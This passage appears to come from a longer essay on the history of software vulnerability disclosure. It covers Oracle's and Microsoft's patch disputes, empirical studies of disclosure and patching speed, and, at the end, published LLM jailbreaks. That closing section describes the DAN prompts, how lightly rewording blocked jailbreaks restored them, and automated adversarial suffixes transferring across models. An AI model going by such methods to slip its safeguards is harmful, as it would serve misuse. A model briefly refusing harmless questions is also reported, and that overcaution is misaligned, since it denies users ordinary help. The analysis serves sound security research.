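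A German researcher, Alexander Kornbrust, had waited even longer. On July 19, 2005, he published six flaws that he had reported in the summer of 2003, and ways for customers to protect themselves. The flaws had gone unfixed for 663 to 718 days, according to Finnigan (2005), in *Red Database Security releases security advisories for high risk unfixed Oracle bugs*. Kornbrust had given Oracle three months' warning that he would publish if its July update did not fix them. Steve Manzuik of eEye said he had never seen a vendor take so long, as Lemos (2005) reported in *Oracle taken to task for time to fix vulnerabilities*.

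*Flaw hunters pick holes in Oracle patches* (Evers, 2005) reports that by October, Manzuik was comparing Oracle's delays of more than 600 days with Microsoft's worst, which were around 300. These are the longest delays a few security companies remembered, so they are weak evidence about the average patch. They show that Microsoft could still be very slow after Trustworthy Computing, and that Oracle could be about twice as slow.

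### Davidson's reply and Oracle's customers

Davidson answered the critics that summer in *Security researchers problematic bunch?* (Davidson, 2005). She attacked the "myth" that vendors are "indifferent slugs" who fix nothing until a noble researcher threatens them. Like other vendors, she argued that every affected version had to be repaired and tested, and wrote that one vulnerability had required 78 separate fixes. She added that Oracle found more than 75 percent of its significant flaws itself, and that no customer had ever asked her for exploit code.

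Litchfield himself had made the point about testing in 2002. Careful testing can explain why a patch is late, but not why it then fails against a slightly altered version of the original exploit. Litchfield also said Oracle had refused his offer to check its patches before release.

Oracle's customers mostly took its side. Dick Goulet, a database administrator, said "so what if it takes the vendor 700 days to patch the hole" in *Oracle Users Shrug at Security Woes* (Vaas, 2005). He did not connect his databases to the web and gave hackers little thought. Mike Wessler, a consultant, had studied some of the flaws Kornbrust published and concluded that an attacker could use them only after getting into the system another way. Oracle's share price rose 0.3 percent on the day Kornbrust published them.

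Evers noted that customer discontent had helped push Microsoft to improve, and that there was no similar wave of complaints from Oracle's customers. Litchfield seems to have understood this, and ended his open letter by urging Oracle's customers to call or email the company and demand better. He also wanted Davidson removed, and told eWeek that Oracle should spend more on checking its patches and put securing its existing code ahead of writing more.

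### Oracle's quarterly schedule and the gateway flaw

In August 2004, a month after Litchfield's talk, Oracle adopted a monthly patch schedule, but it could not meet the deadlines and some of the patches broke customers' applications, according to InternetNews' *Oracle Issues Critical Patch*. After three months it switched to four fixed dates a year, starting on January 18, 2005.

Fonseca (2004), in *Oracle Shifts to Quarterly Patch Cycle*, wrote that criticism of Oracle's slowness had come to a head at Black Hat, which suggests that Litchfield deserves some of the credit. But Davidson said in *Oracles Quarterly Patch Plan Gets Cautious Nod* (Vaas, 2004) that the company had been discussing a schedule for a year because customers wanted to plan their patching. Oracle chose dates that avoided the end of a financial quarter, when many customers would not change their systems. John Pescatore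 of Gartner told Vaas that other large software companies had been waiting to see how Microsoft's monthly patches went. Oracle might therefore have made the change without Litchfield, since its customers wanted it and it could copy Microsoft's example.

Customers got less information than they wanted. Gartner complained that Oracle would not say whether the flaws patched in August affected older versions, so administrators could not decide which servers to patch first. Davidson replied that more detail would help attackers. Lynn had accused Cisco of withholding information in much the same way.

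A fix that misses one quarterly release must also wait three months for the next. On October 25, 2005, Litchfield reported a flaw in the gateway that passed requests from a website to an Oracle database. Oracle had been trying to secure the gateway since 2001. At one point it had declined to fix some flaws behind the gateway, on the grounds that its latest patch kept attackers from reaching them. In *The History of the Oracle PLSQL Gateway Flaw*, Litchfield (2006) recalled finding a way around that patch eleven minutes after reading Oracle's email.

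Oracle's January 2006 update did not fix the new flaw. On January 25 Litchfield demonstrated an exploit at a Black Hat conference, then posted a workaround to Bugtraq. Naraine (2006) reported in *Researcher Bares Oracle Zero-Day Flaw at Black Hat* that Litchfield rarely released technical details before there was a patch. Michael Sutton, research director of the security company iDefense, told The Register (2006) that four failed patches for one problem were embarrassing for Oracle and bad for users.

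Oracle told customers not to use the workaround because it would break other Oracle products. Duncan Harris, its senior director of security assurance, said that the flaw was extremely difficult to fix and would have to compete with others for a place in the April update. But he told Kirk (2006), in *Oracle denies researcher's security claims*, that Oracle could release an emergency patch if somebody published exploit code. Harris presumably meant to reassure customers, but his statement would have suggested to researchers that a flaw would wait longer for a patch if they withheld the exploit, as Oracle asked.

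That same week, the Gartner analyst Rich Mogull wrote that companies could no longer consider Oracle a bastion of security, after Oracle fixed 82 flaws in a single update. Oracle answered that it now issued patches quarterly and was scanning its code for mistakes with tools from another company, Fortify. If the tools worked, they would help customers more than any one patch. Oracle did not say why it had bought them, but it mentioned them in its reply to an analyst whose readers bought its software.

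### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

In November 2005 Moss named Microsoft as the company to copy in dealing with researchers, and Oracle as the one not to copy. Two decades later many researchers had a lower opinion of Microsoft.

In April 2026 a researcher using the names Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse published BlueHammer, a zero-day in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. The researcher published two more Defender flaws, RedSun and UnDefend, about two weeks later, according to CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Doubles Down on Opposition to Public Disclosure*. GreenPlasma, MiniPlasma and YellowKey, which gets past Windows's disk encryption, followed by late May. All six were published with a proof of concept, and most let someone with limited access to a computer gain much more.

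Attackers soon used BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend. CPO Magazine reported that Microsoft took some time to patch certain flaws, which attackers exploited heavily in the meantime. According to iThome's *Nightmare-Eclipse*, Microsoft fixed YellowKey and GreenPlasma in its regular June update. That was between two and eight weeks after they were published. Kornbrust had waited almost two years for Oracle to fix the flaws he had found, though he had reported them privately.

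The two sides disagree about what happened before April. In *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It*, Paganini (2026) quoted a furious blog post in which the researcher accused Microsoft of refusing to communicate, paying nothing for earlier reports and deleting "the Microsoft account I used to report bugs". Microsoft said nobody had shared the six flaws with it before publication. A spokesperson told CPO Magazine that the company does not remove accounts from its reporting portal and could not tell which account the researcher meant. But SecurityWeek reported in *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* that Microsoft had disabled the researcher's account on the portal.

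Both versions could be partly true. The deleted account may have been an ordinary Microsoft login, and the company may have ignored earlier reports but never received these six. SecurityWeek wrote that the researcher had not reported the flaws. But *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) says the researcher claimed to have reported them and sent the exploits too. Paganini pointed out in late May that neither side had given a full timeline.

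A timeline would show whether this case supports Schneier's old argument. If Microsoft ignored private reports of these flaws and then patched them within weeks of publication, the argument still holds for a company to which it supposedly no longer applied. If Microsoft never received such reports, the fast patches show only that it hurries once attackers have an exploit, and publication exposed customers to a risk that a private report might have spared them.

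GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, removed the researcher's account on May 23. Its independent competitor GitLab blocked a replacement account three days later. In a post dated May 27, Microsoft's response center wrote that publishing exploits for unpatched flaws was "never justifiable" and that the company's Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity".

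Many researchers read this as a threat to prosecute people for publishing. Kevin Beaumont was "deeply uncomfortable" with it. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems said both sides might have been unreasonable, but that the world's largest software vendor had to be "the adult in the room". On June 1 Microsoft announced that it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research", though it would still work with the police when someone broke the law and caused real harm. The researcher suggested that Microsoft had already taken legal action.

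The campaign continued after the retreat. The June update contained a record 200 fixes, and hours after its release the researcher published a seventh zero-day, RoguePlanet, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day*. Another, GreatXML, was out by June 12, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Microsoft's bug-hunting nemesis extends vendetta with more zero-day attacks*. TechRadar counted ten by August 13 in *Microsoft's nemesis returns*.

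In September the researcher published exploits for products from CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast, according to Arghire's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* (2026). Kovacs's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (2026) then identified the person behind the campaign as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former Microsoft Germany employee. On November 10 Naceri released SignDrop, which gives an ordinary user full control of a Windows computer, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights* (2026).

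Lynn wanted a clear warning and Litchfield wanted a working patch, both of which would have protected customers. Naceri's grievances were about money, credit and respect, so Microsoft could not settle the dispute by patching faster. In its June statement, Microsoft promised all researchers a professional experience "regardless of past interactions", but this evidently did not satisfy Naceri.

### Whether legal threats worked

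Cisco's lawsuit silenced Lynn and got Black Hat to hand over its copies of his talk. But a packed hall had already heard it, and the attempt to stop it made people more curious. Microsoft backed away from its hint of prosecution after five days, and Naceri kept publishing.

Simpson, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, also cites Voatz, whose mobile voting app had been used in several American elections. In 2020 researchers at MIT found flaws in the app. Voatz denied them, withdrew the legal protection it had offered independent researchers and, according to some of those involved, reported one researcher to the FBI. HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, removed Voatz.

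These examples probably make legal threats look weaker than they are, because researchers who drop the subject after receiving a lawyer's letter don't make the news. Simpson cites a survey by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, in which 60 percent of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor on disclosure. Presumably some of them would keep quiet and others would publish without warning the vendor. Moss predicted in 2005 that punishing researchers would lead to anonymous postings, and a vendor can't negotiate an embargo with an anonymous researcher.

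### Pressure from customers

Like Microsoft's critics in the 1990s, Oracle's critics found serious flaws, published some of them and ridiculed the company's advertising. But they had much less effect on how long Oracle took to fix flaws, most likely because its customers were not angry. By January 2006, Oracle had suffered no mass attack like Code Red, and its users were defending it in the press.

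The changes Oracle and Cisco did make also fit this explanation. Oracle adopted a schedule its customers liked, and Cisco explained its flaw once customers had become worried. In 2026 the objections to Microsoft's post came from researchers, but a vendor needs their goodwill too. Microsoft says it works with hundreds of them a year, and it would learn of fewer flaws privately if they stopped trusting it.

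It is harder to tell whether Oracle was responding to its customers' mood or to the actual danger. Databases behind firewalls were safer than Windows computers, so even a vendor that cared a great deal about security might sensibly take longer to patch them. But an attacker could use the gateway flaw over the internet, without a password, to get past the firewall, and Oracle still planned to wait until April at the earliest. That looks more like a lack of pressure than a response to low danger, unless Harris was right that the flaw was unusually hard to fix.

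The comparison with Microsoft in 2026 is weaker still. By then the company had spent more than twenty years building the staff and systems to release patches quickly, which may explain its speed as much as any fear of losing customers. Attackers were also using three of the flaws, and by Harris's account even Oracle was willing to hurry once an exploit was circulating.

The publication that makes vendors hurry also exposes users to attack. Of the three disputes, the one with the fastest known patches is also the only one in which attackers clearly used what the researcher published. Pete Lindstrom of the research firm Spire Security told Evers that criminals were not close behind the researchers in finding flaws, and that attacks always used flaws that researchers had published. "Always" is too strong, given Maiffret's story of a worm that used an unpublished flaw in IIS. The harm to Oracle's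 customers is unclear, since most were big companies, which rarely discuss stolen data in public.

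## What the data say about disclosure and patching speed

Comparing hundreds of flaws might show how long vendors would take to patch a flaw if nobody published it, which a single case, such as Sun's Solaris patch, can't show. In the best-known comparison, published in 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the home of CERT/CC, found that vendors patched much faster once a flaw was public. Other studies suggest that attackers also act faster.

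### What delay costs a vendor

The Carnegie Mellon group pictured a vendor deciding how many days, t, to take over a patch. Developing it costs C(t), which falls as t grows, because rushing is expensive. Meanwhile attacks cost customers L(t), which rises with t. The vendor bears only a share of that loss, λ, through lost sales and a damaged reputation. It picks the t that minimizes

C(t) + λL(t)

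Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, wrote that λ depends on how willing customers are to punish the vendor and how much competition it faces. Oracle had a low λ because its customers tolerated delays of almost two years. A vendor with a λ of zero would have no reason to patch, which is roughly what Schneier had complained about.

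Here is an invented example, with costs in thousands of dollars. Developing a patch in t days costs C = 900/t, so a 10-day patch costs 90 and a 90-day patch costs 10. Customers lose L = dt, where d is the damage attackers do each day, and the vendor bears a quarter of that loss (λ = 0.25). Waiting one more day saves the vendor about 900/t² and costs it λd, so it releases the patch when the two are equal, at t = √(900/(λd)). While the flaw is secret, d = 1 and the vendor takes √3600 = 60 days. If publication brings in more attackers and raises d to 4, the vendor takes √900 = 30 days.

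| Invented case | Patch released | Total loss from attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | Day 60 | 60 |
| The finder publishes at once | Day 30 | 120 |
| The finder will publish on day 45 if there is no patch | Day 45 | 45 |
| Nobody publishes, but the vendor bears the whole loss | Day 30 | 30 |

In this example, publishing the flaw immediately halves the wait for a patch but doubles the damage, because attackers do four times as much harm per day for half as long. The vendor hurries only because its customers are being harmed. A faster patch therefore doesn't necessarily benefit customers, though the example proves nothing about real flaws, since the damage might fall with a different cost curve.

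The 45-day deadline works much better here. The vendor saves money by waiting until day 45, but each day of delay after that costs it four times as much, so it releases the patch on day 45 and the finder never has to publish. A ten-day deadline would be worse than no deadline, because the vendor would miss it and patch on day 30, and by then the attacks would have cost 90.

In the last row, the vendor cares more about the flaw, but attackers learn nothing new. A finder who announces a flaw but withholds the details hopes for a result like this. If Schneier was right that vendors dismissed such announcements, the announcements did not change λ.

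Telang and Wattal cite a 2004 paper by Arora, Telang and Xu that works out the best time to disclose a flaw. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a paper on programs that pay outsiders to report flaws, describes a later model in which whoever sets the deadline must also avoid pushing the vendor into releasing a bad patch. The simple model leaves that out. It also stops counting losses on the day the patch comes out, although nearly all the losses from Code Red came after that day.

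### The 2010 study

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003, using data from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. The same flaw often affected several vendors, as the xterm flaw had in 1993. Each vendor had to release its own patch, so the researchers analyzed 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs.

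Comparing the average time to patch secret and published flaws would be misleading. If a vendor takes a year to fix a privately reported flaw, someone is more likely to lose patience and publish it than if the fix takes five days. Slow repairs would therefore be more common among published flaws even if publication had no effect on patching speed.

A hazard model avoids this problem by estimating, for each day, the chance that a flaw still unpatched will be patched that day. Researchers can then test whether that chance changes once a flaw is public. A flaw that becomes public after 40 days counts as secret for those 40 days and as public afterward. The model can also include flaws that were never patched during the study, since they are known to have stayed unpatched at least until it ended.

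Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. In a hypothetical case where vendors patched 1 percent of the remaining secret flaws each day, half the flaws would have a patch after about 69 days. At 2.5 percent a day, that would take about 28 days. The researchers' own estimate of the time saved is similar. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of patches that open-source developers apply without public discussion, cites it as 35 days for a flaw disclosed immediately.

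The study also found that vendors responded faster to more severe flaws, as the cost model predicts, since a severe flaw raises L. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source vendors, possibly because anyone who reads about a flaw in open code can write and submit a fix.

Vendors patched flaws disclosed by CERT/CC faster than other flaws. Perhaps they took a letter from CERT/CC more seriously than one from a stranger, or CERT/CC's analysis saved them some work. But CERT/CC may have picked the more important flaws, which vendors would have fixed first anyway.

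Arora and colleagues checked their results against a second public data set and got consistent answers. They may also have understated the effect of disclosure. By late 2000 CERT/CC was publishing flaws after 45 days, so a vendor with a private report often knew that publication was coming. The study therefore mostly compares flaws that were already public with flaws that might soon be. If nobody ever published flaws, vendors might well be slower to patch than any in the data.

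### Derek Jones's reanalysis

The researchers released their data, and Derek Jones reanalyzed it in Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). Before any adjustment, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched longer than those reported only to the vendor. Jones suspected that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first.

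Jones then fitted a hazard model that took account of severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. He concluded that patches took about 35 percent longer when the report was private, and a later version of his model raised this to 63 percent. By his account, private reporting lengthened patching time by about 90 percent for minor flaws but only about 13 percent for the most severe ones.

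He described part of the calculation as "hand waving" and gave no margins of error. The model explained only about 15 percent of the variation in patch times, and the later model explained 23 percent. The estimate could still be right, because an estimate of one cause's effect can be accurate even when the model leaves out many other causes. But it could be badly off if any of the missing causes also affect which flaws become public.

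A more basic problem with the 35 percent figure is that Jones read a positive effect as a longer wait for a patch, when in this kind of model a positive coefficient normally means a shorter wait. His coefficient for private disclosure is positive, and the effect is still positive after averaging over severity and year. Read in the usual way, his figures mean that, for a flaw of average severity, vendors patched private reports faster in 2001 and 2002 and more slowly in 2003.

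The usual reading also fits Jones's other coefficients. Those for severity and open source are both positive, and the 2010 study found that both went with faster patches. Jones may have described his variable the wrong way round, in which case his results would support Arora and colleagues. As they stand, his results neither confirm nor refute the 2010 finding. The comparison before adjustment still holds, and it shows how easily the choice of flaws can hide or reverse an effect.

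### Who decides which flaws become public

People's reasons for publishing or withholding a flaw are often connected with how soon it will be patched.

The choice of which flaws to publish can make publication look less effective than it is. Kornbrust published his Oracle flaws after waiting about two years, so they were bound to be ones that Oracle found hard to fix or did not care about. If finders mostly publish when a vendor seems stuck, slow vendors will account for an unusually large share of the published flaws. Jones's suggestion about dangerous flaws, if correct, points to a bias in the same direction.

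Other cases make disclosure look more effective than it is. An attack may alarm the vendor and also prompt somebody to publish a warning, and the vendor would then have released a patch even without the warning. A finder and a vendor may also plan to announce a flaw and its patch together. If the flaw is made public a day early, the records show a patch one day after disclosure, as though publication had prompted it.

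A hazard model can adjust for recorded severity, but not for an engineer's private knowledge that the patch is nearly ready. CERT/CC's 45-day limit helps a little, because it depends on the calendar rather than the vendor's progress. The best test would give vendors different deadlines at random. Project Zero's 2020 trial was a weaker version of that test, and it left the threat of disclosure after 90 days in place.

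So the direction of the 2010 result is believable, especially since it agrees with what Larry Rogers of CERT/CC and even some opponents of full disclosure said at the time. The exact size of the effect is much less certain, and the estimate describes vendors of more than twenty years ago.

### Share prices

Telang and Wattal tested whether announcements of flaws lower the vendor's share price. They collected 146 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 companies from January 1999 to May 2004, taken from newspapers, news services and CERT/CC. They used 160 earlier days of trading to estimate how each company's shares usually moved with the NASDAQ index. From this they predicted the share price on the day of the announcement, and counted the difference between the predicted and actual prices as the effect of the news.

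After a flaw was announced, the vendor's shares fell by an average of 0.63 percent more than predicted, a loss of about $860 million in market value per announcement. The fall was 0.83 percentage points larger when the vendor had no patch ready, after adjusting for other features of the flaw. It made no statistically clear difference whether an exploit was already public or whether the vendor or an outsider had found the flaw.

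The paper gives the share of announcements that came with a patch as 24 percent in one place and 76 percent in another. The higher figure must be right. Shares fell 0.37 percent on average when there was a patch and 1.49 percent when there wasn't, which gives the overall average of 0.63 percent only if about three-quarters of the announcements had a patch. The finding about missing patches is therefore based on about 35 announcements.

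It is also unclear whether the losses lasted. The average fall was 0.25 percent over the six trading days starting with the announcement and 0.8 percent over eleven days, but neither can be distinguished from ordinary movements in share prices. Microsoft accounted for nearly half the announcements, and its average fall of 0.28 percent on the day could easily have been chance too. That fall was worth about $920 million, much more than the $100 million or so that Gates said the Windows halt had cost. The halt would have been an easy decision if Microsoft's managers had believed that each announcement permanently destroyed that much value, but the data don't justify that belief.

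The share prices are also weak evidence about the effects of disclosure on mailing lists. Telang and Wattal excluded flaws that had appeared only on Bugtraq, because most were unconfirmed when posted. They measured how share prices changed when a flaw was reported in the news or in a CERT/CC advisory. It is therefore less surprising that Oracle's shares rose slightly on the day Kornbrust published.

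### Attacks before and after disclosure

Mudge argued that attackers would find flaws anyway, and Ranum argued that publication creates armies of unskilled attackers. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarizes a study by Bilge and Dumitraş that gives some support to both. Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, and in one case for 30 months. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

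Attackers already had those 18 flaws, so the long secret period is not evidence of how often attackers have a flaw before it is disclosed. It does show that silence can leave customers exposed for most of a year without anyone noticing. The jump after disclosure shows that a flaw known to a few attackers is much less dangerous to the average customer than one everyone knows about.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws that went through limited disclosure. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster, and the risk of a first attack was higher. Here too, the flaws that people chose to disclose in full may have been of a different kind.

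Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks on a secret flaw rose slowly until somebody published it, then fell quickly. Patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined.

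The spike supports Levy and Maiffret's point that attackers study patches, and it is a problem for Culp's plan to withhold the details. The fall in attacks after publication is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Each study used its own records of attacks, and these probably missed different attacks.

### Exploits published before the patch

The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) gives more recent figures on the most disputed form of publication, the release of an exploit before there is a patch. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the study and supplied the data.

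In 2019 more than 18,000 flaws received an entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities. Cyentia found signs of attacks on 473 of them. Three-quarters of those 473 were each detected in use at fewer than 1 in 11,000 organizations, and only about 6 percent at 1 in 100 or more. Over 80 percent of the flaws had a patch, and more than half had exploit code, by the time they appeared in the CVE list.

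When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 47 days earlier. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), which used a longer history of nearly 60,000 flaws published since 2017, found that they came 98 days earlier.

Both figures count from the release of the patch, so they depend on how quickly the vendor patches as well as on when attacks start. Suppose attacks always start 60 days after a flaw becomes public. If one vendor patches on the first day and another 47 days later, attacks start 60 days after the first patch but only 13 days after the second. Slow patches could therefore account for part of the difference that Cyentia attributed to early exploits.

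Cyentia found that customers took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the exploit came before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. It concluded that the argument that early exploits bring quicker patches "holds little water".

But the study measured how fast customers installed patches rather than how fast vendors released them. It also counted from when the flaw entered the CVE list, so customers in the first group may have spent some of their 63 days waiting for the vendor to release a patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reported that early exploits create no sense of urgency among companies. That may be true of the customers in the data, but the study did not test whether it is true of vendors, so the finding doesn't contradict the 2010 result.

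Early exploits might instead have helped people detect attacks that were already happening. Security products recognize an attack by its signature, a description of what it looks like. If many attacks had been going on unseen, a new signature should have revealed a lot of them at once. But less than 0.2 percent of all detections came on a signature's first day. Signatures also tended to appear sooner when the patch came before the exploit, perhaps because everyone involved had been working together. This is fairly good evidence that defenders don't need an early exploit to build detectors, though some individual administrators may still find one useful.

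Cyentia found that flaws with published exploit code attracted nearly 15 times as many attacks as other exploited flaws, at six times as many organizations. Some of that difference must be because people write exploits for flaws that look worth attacking. Cyentia similarly thought that exploit code surged around the day of a patch because everyone realized at once that the flaw was important. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of an Anthropic program that gives selected organizations an AI model to help secure their software, describes the link between public exploit code and real attacks as loose. Many published exploits are never used in attacks, and many attacks use unpublished code.

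Early exploits probably bring attacks forward, since Mitra and Ransbotham found something similar with different data. But the 47- and 98-day figures don't reliably show how much earlier the attacks come.

### What newer records contain

Repeating the 2010 study today would require knowing when each vendor first heard about a flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer emergency center, looked for that date in public, machine-readable records of 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks and found it for none of them. Only 590 of the flaws had a dated patch, and many of those dates came from a distributor such as Red Hat rather than the software's developers.

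The researchers could measure only the time from disclosure to the first recorded patch. The median was 13.3 days among the 365 flaws for which the patch clearly came after disclosure. For another 147, disclosure and patch had the same recorded time. Neither number shows whether publication made vendors patch faster, because a vendor could have known about the flaw for a week or a year beforehand.

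Their work is also a reason to be wary of other people's timing figures. In their first attempt, 40 percent of the attack dates were actually the dates when someone published an exploit. Correcting this mistake cut the number of flaws that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86. They found the mistake because they had kept the source of every date. Readers of published averages usually can't check those sources.

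*Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that about 78 percent of flaws in software libraries became public only after the vendor had a fix, and the vendor announced most of these itself. When a vendor announced a flaw before fixing it, the fix took another 40 days on average. *The Sound of Silence* cites an analysis of flaws from 1998 to 2011, which found that repair times fell and that, from 2008 on, vendors had fixed 80 percent of flaws before disclosure.

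Google, Microsoft and CERT/CC all say they want flaws patched before disclosure. A patch may come first because the vendor was fast or because the finder waited, so the order of events doesn't show whether disclosure deadlines made vendors faster. The fall in repair times is better evidence that vendors changed, but it happened while they were setting up response teams, release schedules and automatic updates. Fear of publication may have led to some of those measures, and the figures don't separate its effect from theirs.

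Open-source projects have an extra difficulty because anyone can read their code changes, including security repairs made before a flaw is disclosed. *The Sound of Silence* also describes a study in which Li and Paxson matched 3,094 flaws to code changes in 682 projects and found that developers had made 70 percent of the security repairs before disclosure. A patient attacker may therefore learn of a flaw while developers still regard it as secret, and before most users have a new version to install.

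### Faster patches and safer software

All these studies measure how quickly vendors patch flaws they have already shipped. A vendor could cut its response time from 60 days to 20 and still make the same mistakes in every new product. The patch date also doesn't show whether the patch worked, so each of Oracle's broken patches would count as a repair in a hazard model.

Fast patching might even encourage careless development. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* describes a 2006 model of a software company that can either release a product early with more defects or spend more on patches afterwards. If the company gets good at patching, it has more reason to sell early and repair later. If publishing flaws forced a vendor to build an efficient patching system, its customers could, in theory, end up with more flaws to patch.

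If each published flaw costs a vendor money, the vendor has a reason to ship fewer flaws. Telang and Wattal thought their share-price data gave some support to this view, but they wrote that nobody had yet shown that disclosure leads vendors to build more secure software. They found a possible incentive but did not examine whether any vendor acted on it.

If investors punish vendors for announcing flaws, vendors also have a reason to announce fewer of them. Telang and Wattal suggested that vendors might do better to put fixes into service packs without describing them, and to announce a patch only if someone else had disclosed the flaw. Garfinkel remembered vendors doing much the same around 1990.

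Testing whether publication led to safer design would require counting the flaws in a vendor's new code before and after it came under pressure, with people searching equally hard both times, and comparing the results with those for a similar vendor that was not under pressure. Microsoft's counts from before and after its Security Development Lifecycle come closest, but they have no comparison vendor, and the worms that struck just before the program began could also explain any change. Public records don't help either, because they list which versions of a product have a flaw, but Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found no dates for when the vendor introduced it.

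## Published jailbreaks and what AI developers did, 2022 to 2026

Software vendors counted the flaws people found but seldom knew how hard those people had searched, so their falling totals are difficult to interpret. AI developers and government testers now report how many hours or attempts it took to find a jailbreak. In 2023 a researcher could often get past a leading model's refusals in 30 seconds. By 2026 experts needed hours to defeat the best safeguards, and in one test lasting more than 1,700 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak. It is much harder to tell whether published jailbreaks contributed to this improvement.

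### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and people soon began sharing jailbreaks for it. The most famous was "Do Anything Now", or DAN. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls it a universal jailbreak.

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted from 803 accounts. Most accounts shared only one, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. From September 2023, about three-quarters of new jailbreaks appeared on websites made for exchanging prompts. Bugtraq's early members had also worked on each other's exploits in public, but many of them wanted the flaws fixed, whereas people who trade jailbreaks presumably want them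 to keep working.

The researchers tried the most widely shared jailbreaks on six models, with questions on 13 forbidden subjects. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5, then the free model in ChatGPT, answered 5 percent of the questions about illegal activity. With an average jailbreak it answered 52 percent, and with the best one it answered all of them. Across all subjects, the average jailbreak made less difference, raising the rate from 41 percent to 69 percent, partly because the list included subjects such as political lobbying, where the model nearly always answered even without a jailbreak.

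Five of the jailbreaks worked more than 95 percent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. By comparison, Project Zero gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public.

OpenAI later made the widely shared jailbreaks much less effective. Shen and colleagues tested them on three versions of GPT-3.5 and found that they succeeded 69 percent of the time on the March 2023 version, 67 percent on the June version and 10 percent on the November version. OpenAI had not announced a new safeguard. The November version refused even harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when the researchers combined them with the jailbreaks that no longer worked.

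It had apparently learned to recognize the jailbreaks themselves, whatever question came with them. Since those jailbreaks were public, this is about the best evidence that publishing jailbreaks led a developer to act. But OpenAI could find them without reading Reddit, because people were using them on its own servers. Publication may have mattered mainly by making them so popular that OpenAI could hardly miss them.

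The fix was also easy to get around. Changing about one word in twenty in the jailbreaks raised their average success rate from 10 percent back to 39 percent, and the best one's from 48 to 78 percent. David Litchfield had found a similar problem with Oracle's patches, some of which blocked only the sample exploits he had sent. Three jailbreaks from smaller groups still worked more than 80 percent of the time unchanged.

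Private reports got little visible response. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, three other developers and FlowGPT, a website where people shared jailbreaks. By the time they submitted their paper, LMSYS, which had built one of the open models, was the only developer to have acknowledged the report. FlowGPT's security team was investigating. Any of the other developers may have acted without replying, so a private report could have contributed to the November change.

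### The automated attacks of 2023

People had written the DAN prompts by hand, but in July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a program could generate jailbreaks automatically. They developed the jailbreaks on small models that anyone could download, and many also worked on commercial models whose inner workings they had never seen. The success rate reached 84 percent on OpenAI's models and 66 percent on Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2.

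Before publishing, the researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their method. They then released the method and the code, but avoided printing their jailbreaks in full and cut the dangerous parts of the models' answers. They gave reasons familiar from Bugtraq: the method was simple, similar ones had already appeared in print, and any dedicated team would have discovered it. They also thought publishing it would do little additional harm for the time being, because many handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating.

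In effect, Zou and colleagues used coordinated disclosure for the examples and full disclosure for the method. They expected the examples to stop working, because the companies had received them in advance, but they did not expect this of the method. They wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could adequately fix the underlying problem. Researchers had spent a decade on a similar weakness in image recognition. Developers almost never used the resulting defenses, which were slow, made the systems less accurate and usually stopped only a narrow range of attacks.

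They were just as pessimistic about filters. Claude's website seemed to check requests before the model saw them, but they noted that such detectors had "universally failed" in image recognition. They thought fooling both the detector and the model would be no harder than fooling the model alone. Anthropic later made filters a central part of its safeguards, so its test results can be used to check that prediction.

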